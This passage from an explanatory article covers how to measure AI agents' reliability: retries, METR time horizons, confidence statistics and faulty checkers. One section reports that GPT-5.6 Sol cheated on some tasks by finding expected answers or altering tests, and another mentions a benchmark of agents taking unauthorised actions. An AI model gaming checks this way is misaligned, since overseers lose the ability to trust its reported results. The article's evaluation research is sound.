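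Changing the instructions helped more than repeating the attempts. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that stopping for a valid reason counted as finishing the job, Astra's accuracy on decisions to stop or switch rose from 23% to 79%. But Astra also began to stop when it should have carried on, and its accuracy in those cases fell from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the 13 models were still right on fewer than half of the decisions to stop or switch.

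Some of these failures are disputable. The scoring software counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent's report sets the result aside. In a sample of decisions to stop or switch, the software scored 17% as correct, while human experts scored 50% as correct. Such a scoring rule is also a shared cause of failure across attempts, because an agent that works the same way each time will break the rule on every attempt.

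### Failed attempts that nobody can undo

Benchmarks normally erase the effects of one attempt before the next begins, as Li and colleagues did on Thinkingbox. Peng and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers on generated data. These setups are the right way to measure separate attempts, but they make retries look better than they are.

Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customer, a checker catches the mistake, and a second attempt refunds the right one. A benchmark erases the first refund before the second attempt, so the task counts as a success under pass@2. A real shop would have paid both refunds, though it might recover the money. If the agent's mistake had been to send an email disclosing a customer's details, the shop could not have taken it back.

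The effect on retries has the same form as that of a bad checker. Let d be the share of failed attempts that do something irreversible, and suppose the checker catches every failure. An agent that retries until it succeeds will then finish the task without irreversible harm with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.8 and d = 0.5, a benchmark that resets the environment gives a pass@2 of 96%. Without the reset, the agent has an 88% chance of finishing correctly and harmlessly within two attempts, and no number of retries can raise that above 89%.

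Those values of p and d are invented, and d varies greatly between kinds of work. It is zero for a proof or a proposed code change, because the user can throw a failed draft away. It could be high for payments, orders and messages. An evaluator could estimate d by comparing the environment before and after each failed attempt. Alternatively, the evaluator could start each retry from the state the failed attempt left.

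### FrontierMath Erdős: two problems solved, or five?

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports the official score separately from the results of extra attempts. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or took an interest in, all open in August 2026. An agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean. In the official run, each model gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends at $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

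Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and variations on the harness. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Attempts that solved it |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

The official run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

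The five solutions are real achievements however many attempts they took, because mathematicians need to find a proof only once, Lean rejects invalid proofs, and a failed attempt does no damage. But comparing five out of 68 with the other models' zeros would be misleading, because only Astra had extra attempts. The repeats also show how much the result of a single attempt depends on luck. In the official run, Astra solved the two problems that it solved every time, but missed two that it solved once in three attempts.

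Lean makes this possible at a scale that human referees could not easily match. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, whose organisers used thirty expert referees to grade 39 proofs. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that the statement captures the original question. An agent also gets no credit if it finds a sound argument but can't write it in the required form.

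Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about earlier claims involving AI and open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that the most impressive results had come from inside AI companies, which disclosed little about how they got them.

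By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), separately lists solutions from official runs, Epoch's other attempts and outsiders. Only the official runs count towards a model's score.

### What to disclose about retries

Evaluators should fix the number of attempts in advance and publish it, because an agent with any chance of success will eventually succeed if it can keep trying. They should do the same for the limits on each attempt. In the official Erdős run, the harness charged Astra's work at another model's lower prices, which gave it nearly twice the intended $300. It disproved problem 1 at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and left that solution out of the score. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because the agent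 had paced its work by the wrong figure.

The report should then list every attempt at every task, including attempts under other settings. GPT-5 Pro took an earlier test, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, twice and solved six of the 48 problems each time, but not the same six. Epoch reported 13% for each run and 17% for pass@2, the share of problems solved in at least one of the two runs. If it had published only the 17%, readers could have mistaken it for the score of a single, better run.

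A report should count reruns after infrastructure faults separately. Long attempts have more time in which to crash and may well be the ones on the hardest tasks, so discarding crashed attempts may inflate the pass rate, even though it seems fair when a server was at fault. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed and five crash, the pass rate is 60% if crashes count as failures and 63% if they are left out. Adamczewski and Bloom disclose that they left out some extra attempts because faults ended them, but they don't say how many.

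Readers also need to know who or what chose the final result, and whether a user would have the same checker. If the result was chosen using the benchmark's own answer key, the figure is pass@k, which measures success for a user with a perfect checker. If a person or an imperfect checker chose it, the report should give the number of wrong results accepted as well as the number of right ones.

A report should also state what carried over from one attempt to the next. In one of the harnesses that Hamdi and colleagues used, an agent's files stayed in place while it revised its program. In the other, each test of the code began with a clean workspace, but the agent still had the record of earlier errors. Evaluators can also keep or clear files and error records between whole attempts. An agent that can read why its last attempt failed might correct the mistake or build on it. Either way, its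 attempts are no longer independent, so 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ doesn't give its chance of success.

The last item is whether the evaluator reset the environment before each retry and, if so, what the failed attempts had changed. After a reset, a success on the third attempt shows only that the agent could do the task once the changes made by the first two attempts had been undone.

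## How long a task can an agent handle at 50%, 80% or 99% success?

A pass rate describes one set of tasks, so it is hard to apply to other work. A manager who knows that an agent passes 62.5% of ShellBench's errands still can't tell whether to give it a job that would take an employee all afternoon. To address this, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. In principle, the same method gives a horizon for any success rate, and people delegating work will care most about high rates.

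### From human working time to a fitted curve

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they do the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who finish it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4) = 2). If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

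An agent then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. According to a March 2026 note by METR on its modelling assumptions, the suite then had about 230 tasks, which would take people from a second to more than 20 hours each. The tasks came from about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gave less weight to each task in a large family.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rates. It assumes that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) depend on the task's length t in this way:

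p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The odds are even when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

### Claude Opus 4.5 at higher success rates

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Newer models have long since passed both figures, but the two are enough to work out the whole curve of success rate against task length.

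At 80%, (1/p − 1) equals 1/4, and 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.58. With that β, the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles. Opus 4.5 would complete about 60% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and about 40% of tasks twice as long as that horizon.

The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of 289 × (1/99)^(1/0.585) minutes, or tasks that take a person about seven seconds. This shouldn't be treated as a finding, because another reasonable curve through the same 50% point gives a very different answer.

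### If every minute carries the same risk

Long tasks have many steps, and errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a wrong one, will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete it 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model of agents' success rates based on this idea. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. This is called a constant hazard, and it gives the agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If an agent completes half of all tasks that are h minutes long, it completes a quarter of those that are 2h minutes long and an eighth of those that are 3h. In general,

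p = 0.5^(t/h), so horizon at p = h × log₂(1/p)

For Opus 4.5, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies a 0.24% chance of a fatal error per minute. The table compares the two models:

| Chance of success | Horizon on METR's logistic curve | Horizon with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 95% | 2 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

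The two 80% horizons differ by a factor of about three, and the two 99% horizons by a factor of nearly 40. A constant-hazard model has only one parameter, so it can't match both of METR's figures. For a 27-minute task, it predicts 94% success, while METR's figure is 80%.

The hazard may well not be constant. An agent that notices and repairs a mistake can still complete the task, though it takes longer. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which flattens the curve even if the hazard within each task is constant. If, at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have one of 20 hours, the agent will complete 74% of 30-minute tasks and 44% of four-hour tasks, because it still completes most of those with the longer half-life. Assuming a single half-life for all tasks, the 30-minute result would imply a success rate of only 9% on four-hour tasks.

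METR tested a more flexible version of Ord's model, a Weibull survival curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall as a task gets longer. To compare curves, METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted each curve to the rest and checked its predictions for the missing family. The Weibull curve predicted about as well as the logistic one. The data therefore don't show which curve is right, although the choice makes a large difference at high success rates.

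A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best in that test. With a shared slope, each model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon adds nothing to a comparison between models. This casts doubt on The Decoder's conclusion that Opus 4.5 improved mainly on longer tasks. The site based that conclusion on the model's 80% horizon, which was about the same as older models', but part of the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons may be noise in the estimate of the slope.

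### Why better results can shorten the horizon

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, warned in a January 2026 note for METR that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the range separately. If an agent improves only at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower and the 80% horizon can fall.

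METR showed a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The model occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all of those failures to successes and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the results had only improved. The 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

This happens because a steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. That lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Some of the reasonable alternatives METR tried cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and some raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

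One alternative caps an agent's success rate at 99.5%, even on trivial tasks. METR based the cap loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. With this cap, no agent has a 99.9% horizon, however capable it is. Similarly, if 2% of tasks were impossible because of errors in their instructions or tests, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. Kwa therefore says that nobody can fit 99% horizons with benchmarks of the current size and quality, and estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths.

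Even the 50% horizon is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 it runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. METR calculates the interval by drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and fitting a curve to each sample. When it left out the tasks whose text was public, about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. Opus 4.6 did particularly well on five public tasks about improving AI systems, and it is good at that sort of work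 in general. The drop could also mean that the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are likely to be there partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The confidence intervals don't include this error. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

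The critic Gary Marcus is right, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that no data exist for 95% or 99% success. He also objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all, but growth in the 50% horizon is indirect evidence of better reliability on short tasks. If the slope stays the same, an agent whose 50% horizon doubles also has double the horizon at every other success rate, under both of the models above. The size of the improvement in reliability depends on whether the slope has stayed the same, which is the part METR can measure least well.

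### Comparing agents with people at each length

Skilled people also fail at long tasks, so a fixed threshold such as 80% may be lenient for ten-minute tasks and harsh for month-long ones. An alternative is to compare an agent's success rate with that of skilled people at each task length. Suppose people complete 99% of ten-minute tasks and 60% of forty-hour tasks, while an agent completes 95% and 65%. The agent meets an 80% threshold only on the short tasks, even though it does worse than people on those and better than people on the long ones.

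This comparison suits a manager choosing between an agent and an employee. It also helps explain an argument Kwa mentions, that a system with fully human-level general ability would have an infinite time horizon. Such a system would never reach a task length at which it fell behind people.

METR's data aren't well suited to comparing agents with people. Its human testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so METR left failed attempts out of its time estimates. Most of the longer tasks have no human times. Matching people may also be too low a standard for some work. If an agent has the same error rate as a clerk but handles a thousand times as many payments, it will get a thousand times as many wrong.

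### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

The fitted curve depends on what the evaluator counts as a pass. An agent can sometimes satisfy the checker without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answers or altering the test. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

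A small difference in scoring can have such a large effect because the curve is shallow. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times, with three honest successes, three cheats and two failures. Its success rate is 37.5% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts and 75% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as success instead of failure raises the odds of success fivefold, from 0.6 to 3. On a logistic curve with slope β, multiplying the odds by 5 at every task length multiplies the horizon by 5^(1/β). With the slope of Opus 4.5, the horizon becomes about 16 times as long.

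The two higher estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also extrapolate far beyond the data, because METR's suite in March had no tasks longer than 30 hours. An estimate of 270 hours is nine times that length.

For someone delegating work, an attempt in which the model cheats is a failure, and arguably worse than an ordinary failure because the result looks finished. Someone testing for dangerous abilities has reason to look at the higher figures as well, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure could then understate what the model can do.

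### What a horizon means for the next task

A 50% horizon of four hours means that an agent averages a 50% success rate over tasks of about that length, though its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. Among six public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not fully mastered, Opus 4.6 passed three on every attempt, two on more than 80% of attempts and one on none. A time horizon, like a pass rate, doesn't show these differences between tasks.

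Kwa's note for METR explains that the horizon measures the human labour an agent can replace, not how long the agent can work alone, and that an agent usually finishes a task much faster than a person would. METR has a separate measure for money, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement.

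A firm also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Kwa says some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly if reliability is critical and the result is hard to check. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a firm can automate. Even if an agent needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to resolve.

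The horizon depends heavily on the type of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within software, human time may be a poor guide to difficulty for an agent. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though the price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need. Kwa says he still doesn't know why price didn't predict success.

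METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes office work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the original paper's list of differences. Software scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The agent doesn't have to work with or against other agents, few tasks require it to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise a single mistake. The last difference matters most for delegating work such as payments, where a mistake may be irreversible.

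METR's benchmark is good evidence that agents have improved at self-contained software and research tasks, though it is weak evidence about any particular job in a particular firm. Witkin goes too far in concluding that it is hard to say what of substance the benchmark shows. METR tested a series of models on broadly the same kinds of task, and the strongest now complete work that earlier ones could not. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

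### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

METR published a broader set of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed publicly available models on skills that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and more open-ended work.

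*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news outlet The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures, Astra would still fail half of such tasks. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply an 80% horizon of less than four hours if Astra's success rate fell with task length as steeply as Opus 4.5's, or about 13 hours with a constant hazard. Astra's slope may differ from both.

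The doubling time of the horizon is probably more trustworthy than its length. An error that makes every model's horizon 30% too long has no effect on how fast horizons grow. The task lengths in METR's original study also spanned a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual times made little difference to the long-run trend. Kwa put that trend at one doubling every six to seven months. But horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original study, or one doubling every three and a half months, which is close to the new figure. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that people haven't been timed on most of the longer tasks, so a consistent error in the estimated lengths could make this speed-up look larger or smaller than it was.

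Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No automatic checker can determine whether an evaluation is worth running. Developers train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, so a long time horizon on such problems may not predict well how models do on work that depends on judgement.

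### Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at work their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours.

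These rates allow a rough comparison with METR's horizons. Taking the middle of each range as 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric mean of its ends), a logistic curve through the two points gives the following:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

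The implied 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Someone could use the same four percentages to argue that progress was fast or slow. But 16 minutes is far below the shortest task in the two ranges, so the 80% figures depend on the shape of the curve, as the seven-second figure for Opus 4.5 did.

The rates give some evidence against a constant hazard. With a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks should mean about 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI reported 35%. In March the prediction would have been 5%, and the reported rate was 13%. The longer tasks may have been of an easier kind, but the pattern also fits a mixture of tasks that are easy for agents and tasks that are hard for them.

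In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks and forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests or from faulty tools. He calculates that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

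Part of that gap comes from the benchmark figure Naam chose. He projected the horizons of newer models using a rule of thumb that links horizons to a general index of AI capability. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times the 16 minutes at OpenAI, rather than 33.

The two sets of task lengths also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time one of its own researchers would need, so a task it counts as 16 minutes could count as more than two hours at METR. Naam argues that his gaps are too large for this difference to explain. That holds for the 33-fold gap, which would still be about threefold if the full factor of ten applied, but a 15-fold gap would shrink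 to 1.5-fold, which is well within the uncertainty of METR's estimates.

His comparison of growth rates is harder to dismiss, because a constant difference between the clocks would cancel out. But the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. The success rate would rise more slowly than the agents' ability if researchers gave better agents harder problems, and faster if they learned which jobs to keep for themselves. A benchmark with fixed tasks avoids this problem, which is a good reason to publish both kinds of figure.

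Success depended more on the type of task than on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run, 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The success rate was only 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones. A manager at OpenAI would therefore learn more from the success rate for a particular type of task than from any overall time horizon.

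A report must also state how much help the agent had. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The agent may still have saved the researcher most of a day on such a task, but someone had to be available, notice that it needed help and step in. These successes therefore overstate how often a researcher could have handed over the task and come back to a finished result.

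Epoch AI used a different standard, the one it expects an employee to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

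## How many attempts does it take to show high reliability?

Kwa's estimate that a 99% time horizon would need about 300 varied tasks at each length is close to what a short calculation gives for any claim of 99% success. The chance that an agent gets through n independent attempts without a failure is pⁿ, where p is its chance of success on each. An agent with p = 0.99 would complete 100 attempts in a row 37% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that an agent is any better than that. A clean run is good evidence only if an agent that fell short of the target would rarely produce one. Statisticians usually take "rarely" to mean 5% of the time:

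0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

An evaluator who sees no failures in 299 attempts can claim with 95% confidence that the agent's success rate is above 99%, because an agent with a success rate of 99% or lower would succeed in all 299 attempts at most 5% of the time.

| Success rate to be shown | Attempts needed with no failures | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
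| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

The middle column follows the rule of three. After n attempts without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is about −3.

The last column uses the chance of seeing at most one failure, which is pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹. For p = 0.99, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 473. With two failures, the evaluator needs 628 attempts.

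The evaluator has to choose the number of attempts before starting. Suppose someone plans 299 attempts, sees one failure, and continues to 473 in the hope of seeing no more. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% would complete 299 attempts without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 99.9% would do so 74% of the time. An evaluator who expects an agent to be only slightly better than the target should plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

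By this standard, the repeated attempts in current benchmarks support only modest claims about any one task. If an agent succeeds in all 20 attempts at a Thinkingbox task, the result shows only that its success rate on that task is above 86%. Succeeding in all three attempts at a ShellBench task shows only that the rate is above 37%.

### Why repeating a task can't replace a new one

An evaluator could reach 300 attempts by giving an agent 20 tasks and running each 15 times. Suppose the agent always completes 95% of the tasks in some line of work and never completes the other 5%. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it can do all 20 tasks, in which case it passes all 300 attempts and appears to be over 99% reliable. With 300 different tasks, the chance of passing every attempt would be about one in five million.

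Repeated attempts at a task are the right evidence for how an agent will do on that task again, which is what pass^k measures. Predicting how it will do on other tasks requires testing it on more tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu make this precise by separating two sources of uncertainty in a pass rate. If an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a much larger population and makes m attempts at each, then

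variance of the pass rate = B/n + W/(n × m)

Here B is the variance of the agent's true success rate p between tasks, and W is the variance between attempts at the same task, which is p(1 − p) averaged over tasks. The square root of the total is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the pass rate. Milletarì and Kundu cite Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the formula. Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding attempts per task reduces only the second.

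One simulation used 20 tasks, with success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, and 20 attempts at each. The pass rate was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, which gives an interval from about 34% to 63%. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of only 2.5 points and an interval from 43% to 53%. An evaluator could get the narrower interval by testing 400 different tasks once each. Even unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would reduce the expected standard error only from 6.8 points to 6.5.

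The first term disappears if the benchmark contains exactly the tasks that matter, and more attempts can then make the estimate as precise as needed. But most readers want to know how reliable an agent will be on their own work, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The formula also fails when every attempt passes, because the estimated variance is then zero, which would imply complete certainty. The rule of three, with n as the number of tasks, gives a more sensible answer. A perfect score on ShellBench's 100 tasks would support a claim of about 97% reliability on similar tasks. Repeating the same tasks would not raise that figure, because the agent might always fail on 3% of similar tasks, and the set might happen to include none of them. A perfect score on Thinkingbox's 507 support requests would support a claim of about 99.4%.

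### Intervals that resample whole tasks

Evaluators often calculate a confidence interval by resampling, which needs no formula. For ShellBench, Koc and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the benchmark, allowing repeats. They keep all the attempts at a task together and recalculate the result. After many draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The choice between resampling whole tasks and treating runs as independent greatly affects how precise a comparison looks. Gemini 4 Carbon broke at least one safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs, 11.1 percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. Resampling whole tasks gives an interval for that gap from 6.4 to 16.1 points. Treating each model's 4,500 runs as independent would give an interval from roughly 9.6 to 12.6 points, less than a third as wide. Gemini is clearly worse either way, but a three-point gap could look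 convincing if runs are treated as independent and be indistinguishable from zero if whole tasks are resampled.

Even different tasks may be too similar to count as independent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 tasks that test whether an agent takes actions the user didn't authorise, such as replying to a look-alike email from the wrong sender. The tasks are built from 47 templates, and those that share a template differ in names, records and wording. An agent that fails one version may well fail the others, so the study resamples whole templates rather than individual tasks. METR takes a similar precaution with its families of tasks. If all versions of a template passed or failed together, a perfect score on the 201 tasks would support a claim of only 94% reliability, compared with 98.5% if the tasks were independent.

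### Five repeats of a recorded result

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examines how well recorded benchmark results can be reproduced. It uses 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks such as pricing financial options or annotating genetic variants. A script scores each result and classifies it as pass, partial or fail.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran all five repeats on 87 of the tasks. It passed 19.3% of the individual repeats, but passed all five on only 12 tasks (13.8%), half of the 24 it passed at least once. Even on those 12 it may not be highly reliable, because five successes out of five show only that its success rate is above 55%.

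The variance of Sonnet's scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between attempts at the same task. By the formula above, one attempt at each of the 87 tasks would give the average score a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and five attempts at each reduce it to about 4.2. Spreading the same 435 attempts over 435 different tasks would have reduced it to about 2.1. The repeated attempts were still worthwhile, because only they could show which 12 tasks Sonnet passed only sometimes.

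Five repeats are also too few to measure instability well. Sonnet's results moved between bands on 25.3% of the 87 tasks. Sediqin and colleagues ran a separate set of five repeats on 50 of those tasks under the same settings. At the first set's rate, about 13 of the 50 would have moved between bands, but 23 (46%) did. That gap is larger than chance usually produces, so conditions may have differed between the two sets in some way that nobody recorded. They report both rates.

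Newer models have the same problem. The team applied its method to Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands, using runs that developers had submitted to a public leaderboard. The five models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Of 180 passes, 68 were on tasks where the result changed at least once in five runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, 21 of 43 passes were on such tasks.

### Why a recorded pass looks worse when someone repeats it

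On Agents' Last Exam, where a perfect score is 1, some tasks gave unstable results when repeated. Among these, tasks with a recorded pass scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average when repeated, depending on the model, and tasks with a recorded failure scored 0.27 to 0.67 higher. Over all tasks, the average change was 0.03 or less for every model.

The agents were as good at each task as before. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. It passes about 50 of them on the first run. If someone repeats only those 50, it passes about 25, so it seems to have become much worse. If someone repeats only the 50 it failed, it passes about 25 of those too, so it seems to have become much better. Across all 100 tasks, it still passes about 50. Selecting the tasks an agent passed favors those where it was lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next run.

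Sediqin and colleagues' figures exaggerate the effect because they average only over unstable tasks, those whose repeats fall into more than one band. If such a task has a recorded pass, at least one repeat must have scored lower. The partial scores are better evidence because they could have risen or fallen on repetition. They fell for four of the five models and stayed level for the fifth.

The same thing happens when a developer runs a whole benchmark several times and publishes the best score. On ShellBench, the pass rate typically had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs, so the best of ten runs would be about 3 points above the agent's true average. Anyone who runs the benchmark again will probably get a lower score, even if nothing has changed. An average over all ten runs doesn't have this bias.

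A lucky result can go undetected if the repeats are compared only with each other. One recorded pass by Gemini 3.6 Flash had a perfect score, but all five repeats scored zero. Sediqin and colleagues' rule classed the task as stable because the repeats agreed, and their other checks didn't catch the pass either. They report this pass separately. A stricter rule would also require the repeats to match the recorded result.

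### When the test itself is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the checker is right. Let r be the share of correct attempts that it rejects and, as before, f the share of failed attempts that it accepts. Then

measured pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks have answer keys that reject correct work, and the checker makes no other mistakes. A perfect agent would score 95%, so no honest agent could reach a measured 99%. An evaluator could try to correct for this, but would need to know the share of faulty keys almost exactly. An agent that scores 94.5% has a true success rate of 99.5% if 5% of the keys are faulty, but 98.4% if 4% are.

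If the 5% of faulty tasks instead accept any submission, an agent that fails all of them but solves the rest will score 100%, although its true rate is 95%. In both cases, errors in the test are five times as common as the failures that a 99% claim allows. More attempts don't help, because a wrong answer key produces the same error each time.

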